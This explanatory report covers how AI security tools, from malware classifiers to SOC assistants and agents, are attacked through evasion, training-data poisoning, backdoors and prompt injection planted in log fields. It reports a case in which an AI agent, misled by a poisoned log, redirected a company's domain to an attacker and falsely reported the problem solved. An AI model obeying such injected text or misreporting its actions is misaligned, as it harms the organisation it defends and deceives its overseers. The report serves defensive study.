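# Secure-by-default design for AI security tools, and how defensive AI becomes an attack surface

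## What AI security tools do and what secure by default means

An AI security tool is a product that uses a trained model to detect, analyse or respond to security threats. Such tools score files for malware, summarise logs, look for flaws in source code and sometimes act against an intruder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a current example, Claude Security, as a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review.

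An AI security tool defends other systems, but it can itself be attacked. In its December 2025 draft Cyber AI Profile, NIST, the US standards agency, separates the need to secure AI systems from the opportunity to use AI for cyber defence, but an AI security tool involves both.

### Three kinds of tool

The tools differ most in what they may do with the material they read.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it may do |
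|---|---|---|---|
| Detection classifier | A file, message or event | A score, or a label such as malicious or benign | Often block or quarantine above a set score |
| Language-model assistant | Alerts, logs and an analyst's question | A written summary or answer | Nothing directly; a person acts on the text |
| Agent | Alerts and logs, plus the results of its own steps | A plan and a series of actions | Whatever its permissions allow, such as changing a firewall rule |

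"Agent" is the most loosely defined of these terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the word has no settled definition. It treats an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. In this report, an agent is a language model that plans steps and uses tools such as a command line, a database or a firewall.

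Suppose a company's web shop receives a request at night from an unfamiliar address for a page that does not exist. The field where a browser normally gives its name and version contains several hundred characters of odd text, all chosen by the sender.

A detection classifier screens requests to the shop. It turns the request into numbers, such as its length and mix of characters, and computes a score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company blocks requests at 0.9 and flags them for review at 0.5, so this one is flagged but goes through. The server returns a "page not found" error and logs the request, including the odd field. An alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks.

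In the SOC, a language-model assistant helps with triage, the first sorting of alerts by how urgent and suspicious they are. When an analyst asks what happened, the assistant reads the alert and the log lines around it, then writes a short paragraph saying that this was an automated scan with no sign of success and is low priority. The assistant cannot change anything itself, but the analyst has forty more alerts to get through and closes this one based on that paragraph.

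An agent would go further. It might search the other servers' logs for the same address, find a failed login there, add a firewall rule and close the ticket before any person had read the log line.

At each stage, the model's input includes text that a stranger wrote. If that text misleads a classifier, one request gets through. A misled assistant gives the analyst false information, and a misled agent may open the firewall to an intruder or block a paying customer.

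### Where an attacker can reach the tool

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence or enter it. A trust boundary is the point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. In the example, people are most likely to overlook the boundary at the log. The company owns the log and its own software wrote it, but the stranger supplied the contents of one field.

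*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for NIST, is the usual reference for the names of attacks on models. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy places evasion and poisoning under predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and prompt injection under generative AI.

Evasion means changing an input so that a detector mislabels it but it still does what the attacker wants. The sender of the web request would rework it until it scored below 0.5 but still probed for the same weakness. Poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from or relies on. If the shop retrains its classifier on its own traffic, outsiders write part of the training set. Indirect prompt injection means placing text in data that a language model reads, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The odd field in the request could hold such text,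 aimed at whatever assistant later reads the log.

Ordinary software has some of this exposure, but security tools have more because of their job. They must read hostile input. A word processor can reject a strange file, but a malware scanner that did so would be useless. Security tools also often hold high privileges, since software that inspects every file or cuts off an intruder needs broad access. And people trust their verdicts, so they tend to stop investigating once a tool labels something "clean".

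Security tools were an attack surface before language models existed. Ormandy (2016), a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws, reported critical vulnerabilities in the engine used across Symantec and Norton antivirus products. Compressed programs look different to a scanner, so antivirus makers write unpackers that reverse the compression. One of Symantec's unpackers relied on sizes stated in the file and could copy more data than its memory buffer held. This flaw, called a buffer overflow, can let an attacker's data run as code. On Windows the unpacker ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with control over the whole machine. The product also intercepted everything the computer read or wrote, so emailing someone a file was enough to trigger the flaw, even if nobody opened it. An attack could have spread from machine to machine without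 human help.

Another flaw was in the code that read PowerPoint files. The vulnerable code ran only in the most aggressive scanning mode, which Symantec did not enable by default, but Ormandy found that certain files made the product switch to that mode by itself. An attacker's file could therefore override the default. Project Zero had found comparable flaws in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye. Ormandy advised makers to run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and warned administrators that antivirus was "a significant tradeoff in terms of increasing attack surface".

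### Instructions and data in one stream

Symantec could fix its unpacker because the overflow was a bug in the code. Prompt injection doesn't require a bug, because a language model takes in the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the log lines as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token from that sequence.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Telephone companies solved a similar problem in a similar way. As Schneier on Security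 recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), control signals used to travel on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands at the network. In the 1980s a new standard prevented this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

Language models have no second channel. Developers can put markers around untrusted text or warn the model about it, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these practices useful but denies that they create a hard security boundary. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no method inside the model can create one. They ask how well an ideal observer, who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text, could tell whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source.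 If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9, even the ideal observer errs 5% of the time.

The overlap is obvious for single words, since the model gives "block" the same initial vector whoever wrote it. But the model's decisions depend on later internal states, which also reflect position and context, and for those states Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it. They add that training on a finite set of examples cannot ensure that a model withstands every way of encoding the same content. They rule out a guarantee, but a very low failure rate remains possible, and the theorem does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides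 which actions to allow.

Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. The test in *ASIDE* (2025) uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and input data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to either the instructions or the data, and a model scores well if it follows the added instruction only when it appears among the instructions.

Training can greatly improve this separation. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) gave two small models reserved marker tokens that ordinary text cannot spell out, and trained them to follow only instructions that an execution marker points to. The success rate of attacks placed in ordinary text fell from 100% to 0.1% on the smaller model and from 96.3% to 0.02% on the larger. For attacks placed in the results of an agent's tools, which are closer to what a security agent faces, the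 rate fell from 99.2% to 5.6% on the smaller model and from 52.8% to 3.1% on the larger. These benchmarks contain known attacks, so they don't show how the models would fare against someone who studies the defence.

The largest models have improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance to indirect prompt injection per query in an automated test, up from 96.23%. But an attacker who can keep sending web requests gets many tries. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, a thousand attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

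### Secure by design and secure by default

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which advises software makers on who should carry the burden of security. In it, secure by design means that security is a goal from the first design decision and that the maker takes responsibility for it. Secure by default means that the product is safe as delivered, without extra cost or configuration by the customer. The agencies compare security features with seatbelts, which carmakers fit in every new car. They also want products to make customers "acutely aware" of the added risk when they depart from the safe settings. The Title Report noted that eight more agencies later signed an updated version.

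By this standard, the default settings matter as much as the quality of the model. An agent that ships with full control of the firewall is not secure by default, even if it comes with a good manual on how to restrict it.

Some of the agencies' advice is hard to apply to AI. They recommend programming languages that rule out buffer overflows and database queries that rule out SQL injection, but there is no equivalent way to rule out prompt injection in a language model. Their advice on defence in depth, which is to design a system so that the failure of one control does not compromise all of it, applies well to AI.

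These ideas go back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Three of them apply directly to AI security tools, but each needs some adapting because Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind checks that return yes or no, and a model returns a probability.

The principle of **fail-safe defaults** is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because mistakes are more likely to be noticed. A faulty check that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a faulty check that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let the wrong person in unnoticed. A detection classifier looks for reasons to refuse, so a low score means only that the model detected little resemblance to attacks, and the request may still be unsafe.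 The web shop would follow the principle more closely if it listed the pages and field lengths it accepts, refused everything else, and ran the classifier on the requests that match the list.

The score at which the classifier blocks a request is also a default, and choosing it means weighing missed attacks against blocked customers. Let *p* be the probability that a request is an attack, *M* the loss from missing an attack and *F* the loss from blocking a legitimate customer. Blocking has the lower expected loss when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as blocking a customer, the shop should block at 0.01. Its actual threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if blocking a customer is nine times as bad as missing an attack. This calculation also assumes that the score is an accurate probability.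 Makers fit the score to past traffic, and attackers trying to evade the classifier look for requests that it scores wrongly.

**Complete mediation** requires a system to check authority for every access to every object and to have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An agent undermines the second requirement. If text in a log leads the agent to change a firewall rule, the firewall receives a valid request from the agent, with no sign that an outsider influenced it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider can steer this way, and David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. A stored verdict of "clean" is similarly suspect once the maker has updated the model.

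**Least privilege.** Every program should have only the permissions its task needs. For a model that is sometimes wrong, expected damage is roughly the probability of a harmful error times the harm it can do. Better training lowers the probability, but the improvement is hard to verify against a determined attacker. An administrator can reduce the harm by narrowing the model's permissions, and can check those by reading a list. David C relays a strict version of the idea, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. The web shop's agent would then have no access to the firewall while reading a stranger's request, even though the company bought it to work on the firewall. Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings rather than absolute rules, and a design that breaks one needs especially careful review there.

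### Failing open and failing closed

Tools can also fail because the model takes too long to reply, a malformed file crashes the parser, or the answer arrives in a form that the next program cannot read. The maker has to decide in advance whether the tool will then let traffic through (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

An attacker can exploit either choice. If the shop's classifier fails open, anyone who can crash or overload it can get past it. If it fails closed, the same person can take the shop offline, and Saltzer and Schroeder count denial of use as a basic kind of security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information. Defenders can also cause such an outage themselves. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world.

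Whether a security tool should block or allow activity when it fails depends on the systems behind it. A mail filter can fail closed because holding messages for an hour causes little disruption. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but still lets people out. Similarly, an agent that loses contact with its model can lose permission to change the firewall while customers' requests continue and the SOC receives an alarm.

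Neither setting applies when an attacker causes the tool to produce a wrong result. If a classifier gives a hostile request a low score of 0.04, it has still returned a result on time and in the right format, so the surrounding software has no failure to respond to.

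## How attackers mislead and poison detection classifiers

An attacker can get a low score like that 0.04 through evasion or poisoning.

Write *f*(*x*) for the score that a classifier gives an input *x*, and *t* for the threshold at which it raises an alert. Let *A*(*x*) be the set of all files that an attacker can make from *x* without breaking the program. Evasion is then a search for a changed file *x′* such that

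*x′* is in *A*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) < *t*

The defender chooses *f* and *t*, but *A*(*x*) depends on the file format and on the attacker's tools and skill. In image recognition, researchers usually restrict *A*(*x*) to images that a person can hardly tell from the original. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that this restriction makes no sense for malware, because the victim never looks at the bytes. An attacker can triple the size of a password-stealing program as long as it still works.

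### Changing a file and changing its features

Most malware classifiers work on a list of features that other software extracts from the file, such as its size, the number of sections it contains or the permissions it requests. An attacker with a copy of the model could calculate which features to change, but would still have to build a working program that has those new features.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why this step is hard. Different files can produce the same list, and some lists match no working file, so no formula can turn a changed list back into a changed file. The attacker has to search among real files, subject to four constraints. The attacker's tools must make the change automatically, and the program must keep its malicious function. The result must look plausible to a person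 who inspects it. The change must also survive ordinary processing, such as the removal of unused code before the classifier sees the file.

Changing one feature of a real file can change others. Adding a writable section to a Windows program, for example, raises both the number of writable sections and the total number of sections. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) found that they could directly edit only 35 of the 2,351 features in a common feature set for Windows programs. They kept 17 after removing those that interfered with one another.

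These obstacles slow an attacker down but don't amount to a defence. Using 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues added working code from harmless apps to malicious ones. Their system automatically produced thousands of apps that evaded DREBIN, a well-known Android malware classifier. The system also evaded a version of DREBIN that other researchers had hardened against such attacks. Each app took a few minutes to produce on average. Text that a program never uses is easier to add than code, and *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that it can also mislead a language model that analyses the file.

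### Why defenders cannot simply lower the threshold

Evasion works by lowering scores, so defenders could respond by lowering *t*. How far they would have to lower it depends on the attack. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an experiment in which Šrndić and Laskov inserted extra content into malicious PDF files. The scores from PDFrate, a PDF malware detector, fell from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. To catch even half of the altered files, PDFrate would have had to raise an alert at about 33%.

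A threshold that low would also flag many harmless files, and harmless files are far more common. Suppose a company scans a million files a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

True alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The company's analysts receive about 1,095 alerts a day, of which 95 concern real malware. About 91% of the alerts are therefore false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one harmless file in a thousand.

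Now suppose the company lowers *t* until the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled a public collection of 3.2 million files and trained a model that detected 94.48% of the malware in the test set at that false-alarm rate. Half the test files were malicious, so about 99% of the model's alerts there would be correct. Among the company's million files, the same model would produce about 94 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

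This also affects what the tool should do automatically. By the rule used for the web shop, blocking every flagged file at the 0.1% setting makes sense only if missing an attack is at least 10.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless file. At the 1% setting, missing an attack has to be about 106 times as bad. If the tool acts on its own alerts, attackers can also provoke false alarms.

### Cylance and Proof Pudding

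In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. The network relied heavily on text strings inside files and had learned to treat strings from one video game as a sign of harmless software. Adding those strings to malware made the network rate it as less suspicious without changing what the malware did. In their post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, the researchers report that this worked on all of the top ten malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

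BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed the researchers' use of the word "universal". It said that the technique bypassed one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and that other parts, such as memory protection, offered further defence. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, reports that the company's internal tests found a success rate of 50%. The centre, a US body that tracks software flaws, judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

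Within three days BlackBerry had corrected the scoring that ran on its own servers. It added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings from working and to make similar ones harder to find. But it thought attackers could "almost certainly" still use the remaining features to deceive the model, because researchers had already deceived similar networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It advised makers of security products to keep signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning, and customers to add another layer of detection, for example at the mail server.

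The other case, nicknamed Proof Pudding, involved an email filter called Proofpoint Email Protection. The filter wrote its spam model's scores into each message's header, the technical information that travels with an email. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, outsiders could collect these scores, build a copy of the model and use what they learned from it to write emails that scored well.

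Attackers can learn much more from a classifier's scores than from its verdicts. A verdict of "spam" shows only which side of the threshold a message fell on, while a score also shows how far away it was, so the sender can see whether the latest change helped. In the simplest kind of model, the score is a weighted sum of *n* features plus a constant. This leaves *n* + 1 unknown numbers, which an attacker can calculate from the scores of *n* + 1 sufficiently different messages. Real filters are more complicated, but an attacker with enough scores can still train an approximate copy and experiment on it without the defender noticing.

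Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argues that the danger was small and rates the flaw as low severity (3.7). The exposed score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring for each recipient in real time, and neither the exposed score nor the engine behind it was used to detect malware.

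Proofpoint left the remedies to its customers, however. It recommended that they turn on a check for invalid recipients, because without one another mail server could return undeliverable messages to the sender with the scores still attached. It also said they could stop adding the header altogether, with "no impact on product effectiveness or core functionality". If so, a product that is secure by default would ship without the header. Some customers used it to see how the filter had scored their mail, but a maker can show them the scores in an administrator's console or remove the header from any message that leaves the organisation.

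Withholding raw scores from outsiders is therefore a sensible default, though a determined attacker can work around it by practising on a public detector. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes that malware made to evade one model sometimes evades others.

The Cylance case also supports a default of never clearing a file on one model's low score alone. Suppose the company in the earlier example runs two detectors, each with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and investigates whatever either one flags. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the malware will get past both. The company would miss one malicious file every four days instead of five a day, but it would have about 2,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000.

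Assuming that two detectors make mistakes independently is optimistic. Content that looks harmless to one may look harmless to the other, and detectors trained on the same files, or on each other's verdicts, will share some mistakes.

### Poisoning through feeds, labels and feedback

Makers of malware classifiers depend on outsiders for much of their training data. Severi and colleagues estimate that a good commercial model needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. To get that many, companies train on files from shared platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file and dozens of antivirus engines scan it. The engines' verdicts serve as the labels. The trust boundary is at the upload page, where untrusted files enter, but the resulting training set can look like the company's own data.

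AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case in which someone added junk files to that supply. Researchers at McAfee noticed that a group of ransomware samples on VirusTotal all had the same compile time. Someone had used a tool that automatically rewrites code to turn one original into many variants. Some of the variants would not run but were still labeled as the same ransomware family, so a model trained on the samples would learn partly from harmless files.

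Outsiders can also influence the labels, because vendors copy one another. In an experiment that Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, described in 2010, the company created 20 harmless files, added a fake detection for ten of them to its own product and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors* reports that 14 other engines took over the false verdicts. (The title refers to a later allegation that the company ran a secret campaign of this kind, which it denied.)

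Kaspersky said it wanted to draw attention to vendors that block files "without actual examination of the file activity". It also said that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, causing false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky. Some vendors still rely on their competitors' detections. When the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives (2025) counts false alarms, some vendors object that a file must be malware because other vendors detect it, which the laboratory calls "copycat behaviour we increasingly observe".

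When engines copy each other's verdicts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If five engines call a file malicious but four of them copied the first, only one has examined it. When Joyce and colleagues labelled EMBER2024, they called a file malicious only if at least five products with no known relationship flagged it, and harmless only if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded files that met neither condition. Requiring unrelated products excludes engines that share an owner, a licence or a public data-sharing agreement, but not vendors that copy quietly. The 30-day delay gives vendors time to correct early mistakes.

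Using a tool also generates labels. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey by a Google researcher who worked against online abuse, covers attacks on this kind of feedback. Bursztein uses the term "model skewing" for attacks that pollute the training data to move the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects. He and his colleagues saw this kind of poisoning attack more often than any other.

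In the example of a million files a day, analysts close about 1,000 false alerts daily, and a tool that retrains on their decisions will usually improve. But an attacker can influence the retraining by submitting many harmless files that share a trait with malware they plan to use later. The analysts correctly mark the files as harmless, and the retrained model associates the trait with harmless files. Every label is correct, so checking the analysts' work would not reveal the attack.

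Some tools are trained on labels that no analyst assigns. Securelist describes an anti-spam model that Kaspersky trains on message headers from its users, using another anti-spam engine's verdicts as labels. An attacker who gets that engine to misclassify a message also adds a wrongly labelled example to the model's training data.

### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker could do through a shared feed without control over the labels. Their attacker adds a particular pattern of feature values to harmless programs and uploads them. The antivirus engines correctly label the programs harmless, a company trains a model on them, and the model learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker can later add the pattern to malware to get it past the model. Security researchers call this hidden weakness a backdoor.

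The researchers' main test used 600,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. They left the malicious half unchanged and added the pattern, which involved eight features, to 6,000 harmless programs, equal to 1% of the training set. Before the attack, a model built from decision trees recognised all the malware used to measure the attack's effect. Afterwards, it recognised on average less than 3% of that malware when the pattern was present. When only 1,500 programs were poisoned, the model still missed more than half.

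The model's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a company that checked only overall accuracy before releasing an update would not have noticed the poisoning. A neural network was harder to poison and required a larger pattern. Its detection rate for marked malware fell to about 5% with a 32-feature pattern and to 0.75% with a 128-feature pattern.

In these tests, the attacker could set any feature. The attack was much weaker when the researchers limited it to the 17 features they could change in real programs. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the tree model still caught between 56% and 83% of the marked malware, depending on how the attacker chose the pattern. When the researchers ran marked files in a sandbox, the harmless programs all kept their harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still worked as malware.

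The attack also worked on other file types. Poisoning 1.5% of a PDF classifier's training data cut its detection rate for marked malware to 21%, and poisoning 2% of an Android classifier's training data cut its rate to 43%.

The researchers then tried three ways of cleaning the training data. The most successful looked for unusual files, using only the features that mattered most to the model. For two of the three ways of choosing a pattern, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files and raised detection of the marked malware above 99%, but it also discarded between 11,000 and 15,000 legitimate programs. When the attacker chose combinations of values that often occur together in harmless software, the same method found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files in the tree model's training set. That pattern was harder to detect but also the least effective, since the tree model still caught 83% of the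 malware that carried it.

To poison one percent of a training set, an attacker would have to get 6,000 files into the feed of a vendor that trains on 600,000, but a million into the feed of one that trains on 100 million. The attacker would also need to know which features the vendor's model uses. A vendor can make poisoning harder by recording where each file came from, limiting how much of the training set comes from any one source, and testing each new model on files it collected itself. These are reasonable defaults for any detector that retrains on outside data, because they don't require the vendor to guess the attacker's pattern.

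### How well current detectors resist evasion

Academic attacks often look stronger than they are because researchers test them on old detectors. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a 2018 classifier that has long been standard in academic research, and describes it as much easier to evade than modern ones. None of the tools tested for generating evasive malware could get past the more advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. The study did not check whether the altered files still ran, but this strengthens the result because such a check could only have reduced the number of successes.

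A classifier that does well on most malware can do much worse on real criminals' files that other security products missed. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first. Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with harmless ones and measured their classifier's precision, the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over the range of possible detection rates. A perfect detector scores 1. The classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.57 on the challenge set.

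Some of that drop comes from the base rate, because only 2% of the files in the challenge test were malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test. But the base rate can't explain most of it, because the classifier scored 0.90 in another test where under 1% of the files were malicious and came from malware families the model had never seen. The challenge files were themselves harder to classify, even though whoever made them had no reason to target this classifier. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, would be a harder test, and it is the one that matters for models that guard other AI systems.

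### Training and certifying stronger detectors

Adversarial training is the most direct way to strengthen a classifier. The maker generates evasive files, labels them malicious and adds them to the training data. The model learns to resist the attacks it was trained on and may do better against similar ones, though that improvement isn't guaranteed.

Certification aims at a proof. Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if, for every program *P* and every program *P′* that an attacker can make from it with a given set of changes,

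*f*(*P*) ≥ *t* implies *f*(*P′*) ≥ *t*

A detector is robust if no change the attacker is allowed to make can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. A monotonic model meets this condition when the attacker can only raise feature values, because its score never falls when a feature rises. Gimenez and colleagues prove the converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic model working on suitably transformed features. Their framework, ERDALT, tries to learn that transformation from examples of attacks.

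They compared these approaches on Windows programs. For each detector, they ran eight ready-made attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught. The table gives the share of programs that none of the attacks could disguise. It also gives each detector's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would produce an AUC of 50%.

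| Detector tested by Gimenez and colleagues | Features | AUC | Programs no attack could disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, no protection | Standard set of several thousand | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Random forest, no protection | Standard set | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest, adversarial training | Standard set | 97.6% | About 95% |
| ERDALT neural network | Standard set | 93.0% | 96.0% |
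| Random forest, easily lowered features removed | Part of the standard set | 95.2% | 100% |
| Random forest, no further protection | 40 that are hard to change | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 40 that are hard to change | 76.2% | 100% |

Only the last row comes with a proof, and it has by far the lowest accuracy. The proof also depends on which features the classifier uses. On the standard set, monotonic trees resisted the attacks on 73.5% of programs, slightly fewer than ordinary trees, because that set includes the proportion of each byte value in a file. An attacker can lower some of these features by adding text, which reduces the proportions of the other bytes.

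Adversarial training did not reduce AUC, and removing the easily lowered features reduced it by about one percentage point. But both defences were tested only against standard black-box attacks, which use only the detector's output, and none of the attacks adapted to the defence. Even for attacks of this kind, 200 failures in 200 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many malicious files a detector would catch at the 0.1% false-alarm rate that a busy company needs.

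Monotonic models have usually been less accurate because they can't treat harmless traits as evidence that a file is safe. According to Herzog and colleagues, an earlier monotonic detector lost about 13% of its detection rate, which its makers regarded as a necessary trade-off for security. MalSets, which Herzog and colleagues designed, reduces that loss for Android apps.

Many detectors add up the evidence for and against an app. Suppose a suspicious permission adds 3 to the score and each harmless feature subtracts 1. Four harmless additions then bring the total to −1. MalSets gives each feature a set of values and keeps only the highest value of each kind, however many features the app has. If *S* is the app's set of features, the *j*th value is

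*r*ⱼ(*S*) = the maximum of φⱼ(*s*) over all features *s* in *S*

where φⱼ is a function that the model learns. The score is a weighted sum of these maximums plus a constant, with no negative weights. Adding a set of features *o* to the app can raise a maximum or leave it alone, so

*f*(*S* with *o* added) ≥ *f*(*S*)

The function φ itself doesn't have to be monotonic, so the model has more freedom to learn than earlier designs did. MalSets also processes each feature as text with a general language encoder, so it can use features that did not exist when it was trained. This matters on Android, where 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year.

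Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets and 12 existing detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, the detectors received correct labels for the 400 apps they were least sure about. The attackers could add up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. One of the five attacks was white-box, meaning the attacker knew the model's internal weights, and adaptive, meaning the researchers rewrote it to suit the MalSets design. No attack evaded MalSets, and under attack it balanced catching malware and avoiding false alarms better than any other detector tested. It matched the best detectors when there was no attack. The researchers used stored measurements of how each fragment changes an app's features instead of rebuilding every app, which if anything favours the attacker.

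Monotonicity also limits backdoors. In their Android test, Severi and colleagues used a pattern that only added features to an app, and adding features cannot lower a monotonic model's score, whatever the training data contained. Poisoned data could still lead the model to give low values to features that a piece of malware already has.

The guarantee covers only additions. It does not apply when an attacker removes suspicious features from an app or disguises its code, and Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that both are feasible.

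## Language models that read attacker-written logs and alerts

Attackers can change the text in a log more easily than they can change a malicious program, because the program has to keep working after the edit.

### From a web request to a summary

When the stranger's request arrives, the server adds a line to its log. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a post by a consultant at a security services company, uses a common log format with these fields:

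| Field in the log line | Who determines its content |
|---|---|
| Address the request came from | The server, from the network connection |
| Date and time | The server |
| Page requested | The sender |
| Status code, such as 404 for a missing page | The server |
| Size of the reply | The server |
| Page the visitor supposedly came from | The sender |
| Browser name and version | The sender |

The server sends the line to the company's central log system, which may shorten or reformat some fields. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists the attacker-written fields that survive this step in a production system. When an analyst later asks what happened overnight, software retrieves the relevant lines and adds them to the model's input.

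Other logs contain text from outsiders too. A login server records the username that someone tried, even if no such account exists. Windows does the same for failed logins, and the LevelBlue consultant found that it recorded usernames far longer than the documented 20-character limit. Defenders also set up decoys, which are fake resources meant to attract intruders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that an attacker who can write to a decoy can expect a defender to read the result.

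The consultant planted text in a web log, a login log and a Windows event, and gave each to a different model to summarise. All three summaries gave a false source address, although the server had recorded the real one. The Windows summary also named an unrelated payroll computer, which could have sent analysts to the wrong machine. These were single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the method works. A maker could prevent this particular error by having ordinary code copy addresses and times from the log to the analyst's screen.

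*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to change a log after the server writes it. The attacker needs none of these, because the request that probes the server for a weakness also creates the log entry. One request can therefore carry both the attack and the text that misleads whoever investigates it.

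Even a blocked request can manipulate an AI agent that reads the log. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes tests by the startup Tenet in which a Cloudflare firewall rule blocked a hostile request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent redirected the company's web domain to the attacker and reported the problem as solved. Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks, says this worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

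### The Watchtower experiment

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text changes a model's output. They tested 48 conditions, combining four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and three tasks. For each condition they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one sender-controlled field of every malicious entry. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then classified each entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

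Some of the planted texts were direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, and others were orders disguised as encoded data. Some falsely claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a member of the security team. The rest copied the log system's formatting so that they looked like part of its output.

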